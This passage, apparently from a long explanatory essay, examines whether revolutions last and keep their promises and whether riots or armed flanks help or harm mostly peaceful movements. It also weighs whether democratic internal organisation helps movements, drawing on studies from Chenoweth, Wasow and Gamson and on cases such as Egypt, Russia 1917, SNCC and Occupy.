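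Cuba had both a nonviolent and a violent revolution. In 1933 strikes and demonstrations forced out President Gerardo Machado and brought a coalition of students and junior officers to power. The students had no armed force, and after about a hundred days the army chief, Fulgencio Batista, removed the government. In 1959 Castro defeated Batista with a guerrilla army. He dismantled the old army and turned his few thousand fighters into a force of 300,000. When 1,400 American-backed exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, his forces defeated them in less than three days.

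The comparison holds many features of the country constant, but it's debatable whether Batista's coup restored the old regime. He had been a sergeant under Machado and had led a revolt against Machado's senior officers.

Clarke writes that nonviolence in the original revolution is a "virtually necessary condition" for a successful counterrevolution. That is too strong, since five of the 22 successful counterrevolutions toppled governments that had forces of their own. Foreign sponsorship also protected new governments in his models, and because so few revolutions were reversed, he could not rule out every other difference between armed and unarmed revolutions as an explanation.

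His measure also counts a revolution as reversed only if the old regime returns, so it misses other kinds of failure. In Libya, rebel militias helped overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 and later fought each other in a civil war, but this does not count as a reversal. A country where the revolutionaries themselves become dictators does not count either.

Someone choosing a method would also have to consider the chance of winning. In Chenoweth's long-run figures, 51% of nonviolent campaigns and 26% of violent ones succeeded. If 72% of unarmed victories and 92% of armed ones are not reversed by counterrevolution, the chance of winning without a later reversal is about 37% for nonviolent campaigns and 24% for violent ones. These estimates are rough because the datasets define their cases differently and critics dispute the gap in success rates. If the two methods were equally likely to win, armed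 campaigns would have the higher chance of winning without a later reversal.

### Egypt, 2011 to 2013

Clarke has studied Egypt more closely than any other case. In February 2011, after 18 days of mass protest, President Hosni Mubarak resigned and a council of generals took charge. Islamists, mainly the Muslim Brotherhood, had united with secular parties and movements in the protests. The army remained intact, but the generals knew that the crowds could return.

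In *Egypt's Counterrevolution and the Return to Tyranny*, an interview with the Washington think tank CSIS, Clarke says the Brotherhood and the generals reached a tacit understanding later that year. Both wanted people off the streets and elections held quickly. The Brotherhood's candidate, Mohamed Morsi, won the presidency in June 2012. He tried to placate the army and decided he could govern without the secular half of the coalition. He also overestimated his support in Washington, where officials disagreed about how far to back him.

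Morsi's former allies began to fear a new dictatorship, especially after he issued a decree in November 2012 that barred the courts from reviewing his decisions. The economy worsened and power cuts continued. A petition movement called Tamarod ("rebellion") organised enormous protests against him on 30 June 2013, and many people who had marched against Mubarak joined. Three days later the army removed Morsi. His defence minister, General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, became president the next year.

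Tamarod took money from the security services, which has led some observers to believe the services created the protests. Clarke, however, considers the anger behind the movement mostly genuine, since the power cuts and labour unrest began before Morsi took office. His evidence is limited because he interviewed mainly members of the elite and could not reach the many leading Islamists who were in prison.

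Clarke believes that Morsi could have survived by sharing power with the secular parties, because a united coalition could have mobilized mass protests against a coup. This happened in Burkina Faso in 2015, when protesters reversed a coup within a week. Stanford CDDRL's *The Fragility of Democratic Revolutions*, a summary of a seminar by Clarke, gives Venezuela as another example. After an unarmed revolution there in 1958, leaders called hundreds of thousands of supporters back into the streets and forced the generals behind an attempted coup to retreat.

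These cases suggest that an unarmed revolution can defend itself without acquiring an army. But Clarke acknowledges that the choices that help a democracy survive can make it less democratic. Colombia's two main parties, for example, held their coalition together after 1958 by dividing power between themselves, which protected the new democracy but kept other groups out.

### What happened to the promises of 1917?

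A revolution may last without delivering what it promised. The Bolsheviks made unusually specific promises in 1917, in slogans before they took power and in decrees soon afterwards.

| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Peace | A treaty with Germany in March 1918, but also nearly three years of full-scale civil war |
| Land for the peasants | Peasants took over the estates, but the state seized their grain during the civil war and forced them into collective farms from 1929 |
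| Workers' control of factories | State-appointed managers replaced elected factory committees |
| Power to the soviets (elected councils) | The soviets came to approve decisions that the party had already made |
| An elected Constituent Assembly | The Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote and closed the assembly after one session |
| Self-determination for national minorities | Finland gained independence, but the Red Army conquered independent Georgia in 1921 |

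The Soviet regime industrialised the country, defeated Nazi Germany and lasted for three generations, but it kept few of its original promises for long. Stalin's government also caused mass suffering, including a famine in Ukraine in 1932 and 1933 that killed millions.

Goldman blamed the Bolsheviks' methods for this outcome. The main rival explanation is that civil war and foreign invasion forced the Bolsheviks to use them. British, French, Japanese and American troops intervened on the side of the anti-Bolshevik White armies, and a government at risk of being overthrown might well seize grain and censor newspapers whatever its principles.

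The order of events helps separate these explanations. Within days of taking power, the Bolsheviks issued a decree, which they described as temporary, to close hostile newspapers. They founded a secret police force, the Cheka, in December 1917 and shut the Constituent Assembly in January 1918. Full-scale civil war began only that May. Some fighting had already broken out, and the German army was still a threat, but the government was restricting its opponents well before it faced its greatest danger.

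Political repression also continued after the war. The main White armies had lost by the end of 1920. In March 1921, sailors at the Kronstadt naval base demanded free elections to the soviets and freedom of speech for workers, peasants and left-wing parties. Goldman was in nearby Petrograd and joined other anarchists in offering to mediate, but the Red Army stormed the base. The same month, the Communist Party banned organised factions among its own members, but it also stopped seizing grain and let peasants sell their surplus. War explains the grain seizures fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the party tightened its political controls while relaxing its economic ones.

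The Bolsheviks' own methods helped cause the war. After they closed the assembly, members of the Socialist Revolutionary Party, which had won the election, set up a rival government on the Volga in 1918 and raised an army in the assembly's name. This sequence fits Levitsky and Way's theory, in which civil war is a reaction to what revolutionaries do. However, they attribute the later dictatorship to fear of enemies, while Goldman stressed habit.

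Some evidence also supports the role of habit. Levitsky and Way cite an unpublished study which found that the Soviet state used much less force against protests from the mid-1960s, after the founding generation of leaders had died. This suggests that the readiness to shoot depended partly on having leaders who had lived through the revolution and civil war. The institutions they built outlasted them, including the secret police, which kept watching Soviet citizens until the Soviet Union collapsed.

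On the whole, the timing supports Goldman's view that the Bolsheviks' early methods led towards one-party rule, although the war probably made that rule much harsher. The timing is not evidence for her claim that any other party would have done the same.

### Armed movements differ from one another

Russia is one extreme, but some armed movements have left behind more democratic states. In *The Wartime Origins of Democratization* (2016), the political scientist Reyko Huang argued that much depends on how rebels support themselves. Rebels who rely on villagers for food, recruits and information have to bargain with them. Ordinary people then become politically organised and start to expect a say in government, and after the war they can press their rulers for democracy. Rebels who live off diamonds or a foreign patron need civilians less and leave them less organised.

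Huang tested the idea by comparing civil wars since the Second World War and found that democratisation was more likely where rebels had depended heavily on civilians. In Nepal, one of her cases, Maoist guerrillas mobilised large numbers of poor villagers during a war that lasted from 1996 to 2006, and an elected assembly abolished the monarchy in 2008. But weeks of mostly unarmed mass protest had forced the king to give up direct rule, so the guerrillas were not solely responsible for the change.

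Rebels who depend on civilians do not always build democracies. Chinese and Vietnamese communists relied on peasants for years and then built one-party states. In Uganda, Yoweri Museveni's rebels set up elected village councils during their war, but after winning in 1986 he kept parties out of elections for almost two decades. Huang's mechanism seems to work only if civilians keep some independent power after the war, and the regimes in Levitsky and Way's study lasted partly because they destroyed such power.

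Costa Rica is a better example of an armed victory that led to democracy. In 1948 its congress annulled a presidential election that the opposition candidate had apparently won. José Figueres led a rebellion to defend the result and won a short civil war that killed around 2,000 people. He abolished the army and, after 18 months, handed power to the opposition candidate. He also banned the communist party, which was inconsistent with democratic principles, but Costa Rica has remained a democracy ever since.

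### Lasting and faithful outcomes

The table places seven revolutions by whether their results lasted and whether they matched what the movement had promised.

| Revolution | Main method | Did the result last? | Was it faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1917 | Armed | Yes, 74 years | Mostly not |
| Cuba, 1959 | Armed | Yes, still in power in December 2026 | Partly |
| Iran, 1979 | Mixed | Yes, still in power in July 2026 | Disputed |
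| Bolivia, 1952 | Armed | No, 12 years | Mostly |
| Costa Rica, 1948 | Armed | Yes, still a democracy | Mostly |
| Venezuela, 1958 | Unarmed | Yes, about 40 years | Mostly |
| Egypt, 2011 | Unarmed | No, just over two years | Briefly |

Some of these entries are debatable. Castro promised social reform as well as elections within a year of victory. His government redistributed land and taught most of the population to read, but never held a competitive national election. In December 2026 Cubadebate's *Recibió Díaz-Canel delegación de congresistas colombianos* (2026) still described the country's president as the head of its Communist Party. Some of the Bolivian government's results outlived it. Before it fell, it gave the vote to the indigenous majority, nationalised the big mines and broke up large estates.

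It is hard to say whether Iran's revolution was violent or whether it achieved its aims. Levitsky and Way treat it as violent, while Stephan and Chenoweth count it as a nonviolent success. Its supporters wanted different things, and many of Ayatollah Khomeini's allies resisted his plan for an Islamic republic. Even Khomeini's own project may not have lasted. The Doha Institute's *Did all that was solid melt into air?* argues that the original project ended in 1989, when the regime changed the constitution so that Ali Khamenei, who lacked the required religious rank, could succeed him.

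Seven hand-picked cases can't show how common each outcome is, but they can test absolute claims. Russia and Cuba rule out the claim that domination never lasts. Costa Rica is a strong counterexample to Goldman's claim that no revolution can liberate people unless its means match its purposes. Her defenders could reply that Figueres fought only for the limited purpose of upholding an election. Figueres and Castro both won by force, but Figueres disbanded the army and handed over power, while Castro built a much larger army and stayed in power. Figueres could do without an army partly because other countries in the Americas helped to stop his exiled opponents when they invaded from Nicaragua.

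## Does some violence help or harm a mostly peaceful movement?

Comparisons of guerrilla armies with protest movements are hard to interpret because the two differ in much more than their methods. A better test is to compare movements that stayed peaceful with similar ones in which some people threw stones, burned cars or took up arms. These movements can share a goal and an opponent and differ mainly in discipline. If means shape ends as closely as Gandhi believed, even a small amount of violence should do some damage.

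Selection effects are still possible because police who shoot at marchers may provoke a riot, and activists may turn to violence when their movement is already losing.

### Riots within unarmed campaigns

Mohammad Ali Kadivar, who linked long unarmed campaigns to durable democracies, has also studied violence within such campaigns. In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, Kadivar and Ketchley (2018) define unarmed collective violence as an episode in which at least two civilians, acting with some coordination, harm people or property without firearms or explosives. They count attacks with petrol bombs as unarmed because civilians usually improvise the bombs.

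Unarmed violence is common in campaigns that some researchers call nonviolent. Kadivar and Ketchley examined the 82 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2010 and searched news reports for violence by the pro-democracy movement. Forty-three transitions involved an unarmed campaign, and in 30 of these, participants rioted, fought the police or destroyed property. The 30 include some of the best-known examples of peaceful revolution. Solidarity's supporters in Poland threw stones at police after the government declared martial law, and Serbian protesters set fire to the state television station on the day they occupied parliament in 2000.

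So a movement can help bring about democracy without strict discipline. But these counts do not show that riots help, because they cover only successful transitions, and failed movements may have rioted just as often.

Kadivar and Ketchley used a computer-coded record of Reuters news reports on 103 non-democracies from 1990 to 2004. They counted each type of protest in each month and checked whether the country became substantially freer the next month, defined as a rise of at least three points on the 21-point Polity scale. There were 88 such rises. The table shows how much the chance of such a rise increased when a type of protest became more frequent by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation.

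| Type of event | Increase in the chance of liberalisation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Riots | 8% | Yes |
| Property damage and graffiti | 13% | Yes |
| Picketing and parades | 15% | Yes |
| Demonstrations, peaceful or violent | 19% | Yes |
| Protests that put participants at risk | 16% | No |
| Sit-ins and occupations | 1% | No |

Riots were associated with liberalisation, but picketing and demonstrations were associated at least as strongly. Peaceful and violent protests tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. When Kadivar and Ketchley put both into one model, the estimate for unarmed violence was still positive but no longer statistically significant. Their riot category is also very broad and includes prison uprisings and football riots.

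They found no significant link between riots and later losses of freedom, but the data contain only 20 such losses, so this is weak evidence that riots are harmless. Two earlier studies using yearly data from the New York Times were less favourable to rioting. One found that riots had no effect on democratisation, and the other found that military dictatorships were less likely to break down where there had been riots.

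Egypt in 2011 shows how riots might help. Residents burned between a quarter and a third of the country's police stations, most often in the home districts of protesters who had been killed. On 28 January, commanders ordered the police off the streets to regroup at their stations, which left peaceful protesters free to occupy the squares. Fewer protesters died in the following days, and the crowds grew. By Kadivar and Ketchley's measure, the elections that followed would count as progress towards democracy, even though the army reversed that progress in 2013.

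Some researchers conclude that staying unarmed may matter more than staying strictly nonviolent. Their evidence is stronger for the claim that riots do not usually prevent liberalisation than for the claim that riots cause it.

### Two theories about radical flanks

A radical flank is the part of a movement that uses more extreme methods or makes more extreme demands than the rest. Some scholars think a threatening flank helps moderates, because an official who would normally ignore a moderate leader may agree to talk if the alternative is dealing with people who burn down government offices. Donors may reason the same way. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that moderate American civil rights organisations received more money after urban riots and the rise of the more militant Black Power movement.

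Other scholars think a violent flank hurts everyone in the movement. It gives the government an excuse to arrest peaceful members too, and it keeps away people who would join a march but not a street battle. It also makes repression less likely to backfire.

In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), Chenoweth and Schock tested these theories on the 106 nonviolent campaigns in the original dataset. They recorded whether an armed group was active at the same time, either inside the movement or elsewhere in the country. They did not count stone-throwing, so their results do not contradict Kadivar and Ketchley's.

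Armed groups had no significant overall effect on whether the peaceful campaign won. But campaigns with armed groups alongside them attracted fewer participants, and smaller campaigns were less likely to succeed, so Chenoweth and Schock infer that armed groups do indirect harm. In its summary, the War Prevention Initiative adds that armed groups from inside the movement appeared to reduce its chances of success. The causation could also run the other way, with low participation in the peaceful campaign leading activists to take up arms.

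The researchers also compared four cases. In Burma in 1988 and South Africa from 1952 to 1961, they found strong negative effects, and both campaigns failed. In the Philippines from 1983 to 1986 and South Africa from 1983 to 1994, they found both helpful and harmful effects, and both campaigns succeeded. According to Waging Nonviolence (2017), an online magazine about protest movements, armed groups matter more when a peaceful campaign cannot distance itself from them. The earlier South African case is hard to interpret because the ANC took up arms only as that campaign was ending, at least partly in response to the failure of peaceful protest.

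Chenoweth and Schock conclude that large nonviolent campaigns often succeed despite violent flanks but seldom because of them. In a later review of the research, *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2023) distinguishes organised armed violence, which appears to reduce an otherwise peaceful movement's chances of success, from unarmed collective violence, whose effects are more ambiguous.

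### Experiments on public support

Experiments can avoid the problem of violence arising in difficult circumstances, because researchers randomly assign who reads about it. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments in the United States, one about animal rights with 1,116 participants and one about climate change with 1,656. Participants first read about a group whose tactics were either peaceful or radical. In the climate experiment, the radical version damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

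The moderate group was more popular when the other group had used radical tactics. Its average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both effects are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. Radical demands without radical tactics had no significant effect on support for the moderates. Simpson and colleagues attribute the increase to a contrast effect, in which radical tactics make the moderates look more reasonable by comparison.

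In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the radical group by almost a full point, about four times as much as they raised support for the moderates. Participants' views on wider issues, such as eating less meat or supporting climate policies, did not change. A radical group that makes a moderate organisation more popular may therefore do little for the cause they share.

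Two of the same researchers had earlier found a more harmful effect. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, reported three experiments in which tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property reduced support for the cause itself. The results may differ because the later experiments gave participants a separate, peaceful group to prefer. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, tested reactions to environmental protests in two experiments, with 485 and 455 participants. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the first experiment, but in the second it mainly reduced support for the radicals.

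Simpson and colleagues point out that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes people more likely to contrast them. Real movements have less control over how the public sees them, and opponents can try to persuade people that the peaceful group and the stone-throwers are the same.

### American riots and elections

Two studies of American voters reach opposite conclusions about riots. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow examined Black-led protests and presidential elections between 1964 and 1972. He measured support for Black interests by the Democratic vote, because the party was by then closely associated with civil rights. He compared counties that had a protest within 100 miles in the two years before an election with similar counties that did not. To isolate the reaction of white voters, he also separately analyzed counties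 that were at least 90% white. Nonviolent protests nearby increased the Democratic vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while violent protests reduced it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

Wasow attributes much of this difference to news coverage. After nonviolent protests, newspapers wrote more about civil rights, even if police had attacked the marchers. After violent protests, they wrote more about riots and disorder, whether or not the police had been violent. A disciplined movement could therefore gain from repression, as the theory of backfire predicts, but lose that advantage if its members used violence.

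He also studied the 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968. He used rainfall as an instrumental variable, because rain keeps people off the streets, and estimated that violent protests reduced the Democratic vote in mostly white counties that November by 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain before the assassination, or after the main week of rioting, did not predict the vote, which supports his interpretation. But rain falls across whole regions, and those regions may have been changing politically for other reasons. A simpler comparison of the same protests gave a smaller effect of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

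Using an estimate near the lower figure, Wasow simulated the 1968 election without these riots. The Democrat Hubert Humphrey defeated Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations. This assumes that all the votes Humphrey lost went to Nixon and that nothing else about the election would have changed.

*Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (Enos, Kaufman and Sands, 2019) studies the 1992 Los Angeles riot. The riot began after a jury acquitted four police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black man. It left 54 people dead and caused about $1 billion of damage. About a month later, Californians voted on several ballot measures, including one to fund public schools.

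The researchers compared this vote with a similar one in 1990, then subtracted the change in support for university funding, which voters were less likely to connect with the rioters' demands. Support for schools rose relative to support for universities among both Black and white voters. If people had just become more supportive of education spending in general, support for both should have risen.

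Summarizing their own work in *Will the violent yellow vest protests backfire?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018), the researchers report that voters closest to the riot changed the most, while those in the rest of California did not become more supportive. Unprecedented numbers of people in Los Angeles also registered to vote, most of them as Democrats.

The riot's effect is difficult to separate from that of the acquittal that provoked it, because anger at the verdict might have brought people to the polls even if nobody had rioted. Enos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the combined effect of several events. But they found that the shift was more closely related to distance from the riot than to distance from other Black neighbourhoods, which makes the verdict alone a less convincing explanation.

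#### Why the two studies disagree

The studies covered different voters and different kinds of votes. Wasow's main results concern white voters in presidential elections, most of whom learned about the protests from the news. Enos and colleagues studied Black and white residents within about 30 kilometres of a riot who were voting on school funding. People who live near a riot may know the problems behind it, share the rioters' anger or want to prevent another one, so they have more reason to respond with sympathy than people who see only burning shops on television.

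The studies also cover different periods. Wasow's data include more than 750 violent protests over several years, while Enos and colleagues studied one riot in 1992. Commenting on Wasow's work in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Enos warned against applying lessons from the 1960s too directly, because racial tension was then close to its peak for the century and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones. National opinion in 1992 was also fairly sympathetic. In one survey after the riot, 51% of respondents wanted more emphasis on social services and 37% wanted more on law and order.

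Both findings could therefore be right. Riots may mobilise people who share the rioters' grievances while frightening voters elsewhere, and the net effect would depend on who decides the issue. This backlash is a greater risk for a minority that needs national support than for a local majority. But neither study measured how nearby and distant voters reacted to the same riot in a presidential election, so this explanation remains untested.

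### Concessions and lasting results

Riots seem most likely to help when a movement wants a quick concession. In *Violence, What is It Good for?* (2024), Onursal, Hobbs and Wright studied 119 countries from 1990 to 2019 and found that governments gave in to protesters more often in years with more riotous protests. They argue that repeated riots exhaust a government's resources and its will to resist.

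*Unarmed Militancy* (Bjork-James, 2020) describes an example from Cochabamba, Bolivia, where a private company had taken over the water system and raised prices. In February 2000, farmers, workers and other residents planned a peaceful march to the main square. Police blocked their way, and the protesters built barricades and threw stones. The police fired more than 7,000 canisters of tear gas over two days before giving up the square. The government agreed to restore the old prices and renegotiate the company's contract, then cancelled it after more protests in April. Bjork-James argues that the protesters kept public support because they remained less violent than the police.

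It is unclear how much of this success came from violence and how much from disruption. A blocked road costs a government money even if the protesters are peaceful. Brian Martin makes a similar point in *Responses to critiques of nonviolence* (2022), a reply to Benjamin Case, who argues that riots help American movements. Many American marches are legal and routine, so comparing them with riots mostly shows that disruption works better than no disruption. Martin thinks it would be fairer to compare riots with factory occupations or pipeline blockades. He adds that rioting cannot be prefigurative, since it is hard to imagine a desirable society in which people riot routinely.

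Most of the main studies also measure outcomes over a short period.

| Study | Type of violence | Outcome | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadivar and Ketchley | Riots and property damage | Rise in democracy score | The next month |
| Chenoweth and Schock | Armed groups | Campaign reaches its goal | Within a year of its peak |
| Simpson and colleagues | Radical tactics described in a text | Support for moderates | Immediately |
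| Wasow | Violent protests | Presidential vote | Within about two years |
| Enos and colleagues | One riot | Votes on school funding | About a month later |
| Enos and colleagues | One riot | Voter mobilisation | In later elections too |
| Onursal and colleagues | Riotous protests | Government concessions | The same year |

Only Enos and colleagues followed an effect for long. The increase in voter mobilisation lasted more than a decade, according to a summary of their study by the textbook publisher PoliSciData. This is evidence of a lasting change in who took part in politics, but not of better schools or policing. Wasow suggests that the 1968 election helped establish a "law and order" politics that lasted for half a century, but his voting data end in 1972.

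None of these studies tests whether a new democracy survives longer if the movement behind it avoided violence completely. Neither does the research on durability, because many of the campaigns it counts as nonviolent included riots. Its findings therefore apply to mostly peaceful movements, and they give no reason to think that occasional stone-throwing ruins a democracy later. One could test this roughly by comparing the 30 unarmed transitions on Kadivar and Ketchley's list that involved violence with the 13 or so that did not, but with so few cases, only a very large difference would be detectable.

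## Do movements that run themselves democratically achieve more?

The Jura anarchists objected to central command rather than to violence. To test their view, we need to look at who makes decisions inside a movement and whether more democratic movements get better results. According to one well-known theory, large movements cannot even stay democratic.

### The iron law of oligarchy

The German sociologist Robert Michels was an active member of Germany's Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). The party was the first socialist party in the world to reach a million members, and it wanted a more equal and democratic society. Michels argued in his 1911 book *Political Parties* that the party's officials had taken control of it.

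Michels accepted that workers have to organise, writing in *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from the book, that democracy is "inconceivable without organization". But a million members cannot run a party from day to day, so they employ full-time officials, who soon know far more about its business than the members. Delegate conferences controlled these officials mainly in theory, according to the encyclopedia article *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*. Officials who had once been workers also gained a salary and a social position that depended on the party's survival. They came to treat the organisation as an end in itself instead of a means to revolution. Michels summed up his "iron law" as "Who says organization, says oligarchy."

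If Michels was right, a democratic movement that grows large enough to win cannot keep its means consistent with its ends. But one party's history is not enough to establish a law. Another encyclopedia entry, *Michels, Robert*, describes his starting hypothesis more cautiously, as a strong tendency that is a serious and perhaps insurmountable obstacle to democratic values. Jacobin accepts that large parties have such a tendency.

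The best-known exception is the American printers' union that Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956). It had two permanent internal parties, and its leaders regularly lost elections and gave up their posts. The three sociologists thought this depended on unusual conditions, such as printers' habit of spending their free time together. The case shows that oligarchy is not inevitable, though it is consistent with a tendency toward oligarchy.

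### Hidden leaders in small groups

Small groups without officials may still have the problem that Michels described. Many American feminists organised this way in the late 1960s. Freeman (1972) argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that these groups had leaders too, but could not hold them to account.

In her view, any group that stays together develops a structure, and it can choose only whether to make the rules explicit. Without explicit rules, power goes to friends who talk to each other outside meetings. They hear news first and form opinions before the rest of the group has discussed anything. Because the group never gave them this power, it can't take it away. In the movement's early days, being married to a man in the New Left often helped a woman join the inner circle, because these men had mailing lists and printing presses. Women with full-time jobs rarely had time to build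 the necessary friendships.

Freeman thought such groups were good at helping women talk about their lives but bad at getting most other things done. They could manage a task if it was specific, the members were similar and in constant contact, and no one's skills were indispensable. These conditions usually limited them to about five people, or 10 to 15 if they split into overlapping teams. The limit is partly explained by how quickly the number of relationships grows with group size. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five people have 10 relationships to maintain, 15 people have 105, and 300 people have 44,850.

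Her remedy was for groups to spread and rotate authority rather than centralize it, choose people for specific tasks, make them answer to the members, and share information and resources widely. She also thought it was often healthy for two networks of friends to compete for formal positions, because the other members could then choose between them. The printers' union worked in much the same way.

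Freeman based her argument on experience in the movement and did not count how often groups failed. Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974) that Freeman had distorted the purpose of leaderless groups. Levine argued that a lack of formal structure works against elites in small groups whose members trust each other. Even if she is right about small groups, her argument does not help a movement that has to coordinate thousands of strangers.

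### Gamson's 53 American groups

The sociologist William Gamson provided the first systematic evidence in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He took a random sample of 53 "challenging groups" active in the United States between 1800 and 1945, a large share of them trade unions. As Giugni (1994) explains in *The outcomes of social movements*, Gamson judged success by whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages during the challenge or its aftermath. These two criteria give four possible outcomes.

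| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Not accepted** | Pre-emption | Collapse |

In Fuller's review *What Works?* (2005), 49% of groups won most or all of the advantages they sought. Successful groups tended to be bureaucratic and centralised and to avoid splitting into factions. Bureaucratic groups won new advantages about 62% of the time, compared with 38% for the rest.

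This counts less against democratic organising than it seems to. Gamson called a group bureaucratic if it had a written constitution, a list of members and several levels of organisation. A union with elected branch officers could meet this definition and follow all of Freeman's advice. His finding about centralisation challenges the anarchists more directly, because it concerns whether one leader or committee held power or local branches stayed independent.

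Groups that used violence also did well. Six of the eight won new advantages, compared with none of the seven that suffered violence without using it. Gamson thought groups used violence when they were already confident and their targets were unpopular, which is a selection effect, so he did not conclude that violence causes success. Eight groups are also too few to support a general rule.

Because Gamson published his data, other researchers could reanalyse them. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, describes four main attempts:

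- **Steedly and Foley (1979)** found that groups did best when they did not try to replace their opponents. Having allies, avoiding factions and making limited demands also helped.
- **Goldstone (1980)** found that neither organisation nor tactics affected success. He argued that groups won when national crises gave them an opening.
- **Mirowsky and Ross (1981)** found that factors under the protesters' control mattered more than outside support or circumstances. Beliefs and goals mattered most, followed by organisation.
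- **Frey and colleagues (1992)** again found that factions, and the goal of replacing an opponent, reduced a group's chances.

The evidence that factions and very ambitious goals do harm is stronger than the evidence that central command helps. Success may also have made groups more bureaucratic, since a growing union collects more dues and can hire staff. Gamson measured whether groups won, not whether their gains lasted or whether the members of a centralised group had any say in its demands.

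Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward went further than Goldstone and argued that poor people's movements win by avoiding strong organisation. In their account, poor people have power when they disrupt institutions, for example by refusing to work or pay rent, and building a formal organisation diverts energy from this. But they also argued that governments usually withdraw concessions once the disorder ends. If so, a movement without lasting organisation may win quickly and then be unable to defend its gains.

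### The case for participation

In *Freedom Is an Endless Meeting* (2002), the sociologist Francesca Polletta argued that participatory democracy is practical as well as admirable. She drew on more than 100 interviews with activists and a century of American movements. In her account, taking part in decisions gives people a reason to stay committed, teaches them political skills, and produces new tactics because more people contribute ideas.

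Research on leadership gives this argument some support. Fuller cites work by Marshall Ganz, a former organiser with the United Farm Workers, who found that teams with varied backgrounds developed better strategies than single leaders. Teams also did better when they were accountable to regular, open meetings and when the organisation relied on its members for money. The union later illustrated the risk of losing these features. Its leader, Cesar Chavez, drove out many experienced staff in the late 1970s, and the union shrank.

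### The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee

Polletta's most detailed case is the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), which Black students founded in April 1960 to connect local sit-ins against segregation. Her *How Participatory Democracy Became White* (2005) uses SNCC's minutes, recordings and letters, along with later interviews, to trace how members made decisions.

From the start, SNCC left local groups free to run their own protests and tried to reach decisions by consensus. The reasons were partly moral, as its founders wanted the organisation to resemble the society they hoped to build, without racial or other hierarchies. They were also practical, because formal parliamentary rules favoured confident students from the North, who knew how to use them.

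The practical case for democratic methods became stronger in 1962, when SNCC organisers moved into the Deep South to register Black voters. An organiser presented a problem at a meeting, and local residents discussed the options and decided. Many had never taken part in politics, and white officials had long treated them as unfit to do so. The meetings taught them to weigh risks, plan and see themselves as leaders. Local control also let projects adapt to conditions in each county, and individual organisers started SNCC's most successful projects. In these years democratic methods and effectiveness seem to have reinforced each other.

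#### Why SNCC gave up consensus

In the summer of 1964, more than 800 volunteers, most of them white, came to Mississippi to work on campaigns there. Enough stayed to double SNCC's staff, and its budget reached about a million dollars. SNCC's executive secretary, James Forman, proposed a central structure that could compete with larger civil rights organisations. Field organisers objected that this would take money and decisions away from local projects. A week-long retreat that November produced no agreement.

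The usual explanation is that SNCC had grown too large for consensus. One former staff member remembered about 300 people talking for a whole day without agreeing on a programme. Polletta doubts that size was the main cause, because SNCC had already grown a great deal without abandoning its methods, and the same disputes broke out in local projects with fewer than a dozen workers.

She thinks the deeper problem was that nobody knew what to do next. The Democratic Party had refused to replace Mississippi's segregationist convention delegates with the movement's own, and organisers disagreed about whether to keep working with it. They had also promised to "let the people decide", but the people often wanted nursery schools and milk programmes when the organisers wanted something more radical. Staff began to attack each other's suggestions as manipulation. "Who decided that?" became a dreaded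 question, and some people stopped proposing anything.

Racial tension made the argument harder to resolve. Many Black staff resented the newcomers but found this hard to discuss in mixed meetings. Many supporters of the looser structure were Black, and some supporters of central control were white. Yet consensus came to seem like a white habit, even though Black Southern organisers had used it partly to limit the influence of white Northerners.

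The centralisers won in February 1965 and began reviewing every staff member's work, but the new structure did not give SNCC a programme. By November, SNCC had a third as many staff in Mississippi as a year earlier. This decline after centralisation is evidence against the view that consensus was the main thing holding SNCC back, though exhaustion and racial conflict could also explain the departures. It does not show that SNCC would have done better by keeping consensus, and Polletta thinks the organisation probably needed some change by then.

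SNCC fell apart within a few years, but some of the local leadership it encouraged lasted longer. In Lowndes County, Alabama, its organisers helped residents set up an independent party in 1966. The party's candidates lost that year, but voters elected its first chairman, John Hulett, sheriff in 1970. This suggests that training local people mattered more than whether the national office used a vote or a consensus rule. It does not prove the value of consensus, because the project followed SNCC's turn towards stronger leadership.

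### Occupy and its assemblies

The protest camps of 2011 tried participatory democracy on a much larger scale. Occupy Wall Street began in a New York park on 17 September and spread to hundreds of cities. Its main decision-making body was the general assembly, which anyone could join. Facilitators kept a list of speakers and often moved people who had not yet spoken up the list. Because the city restricted loudspeakers, the crowd repeated each speaker's words in short phrases so that people at the back could hear.

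Participants wiggled their raised fingers to show agreement and crossed their arms to block a proposal on principle. Polletta points out that hand signals speed up decisions, though activists sometimes mock them as self-indulgent. If participants could not reach consensus, the New York assembly could pass a proposal with 90% support. Working groups handled food, medical care and cleaning.

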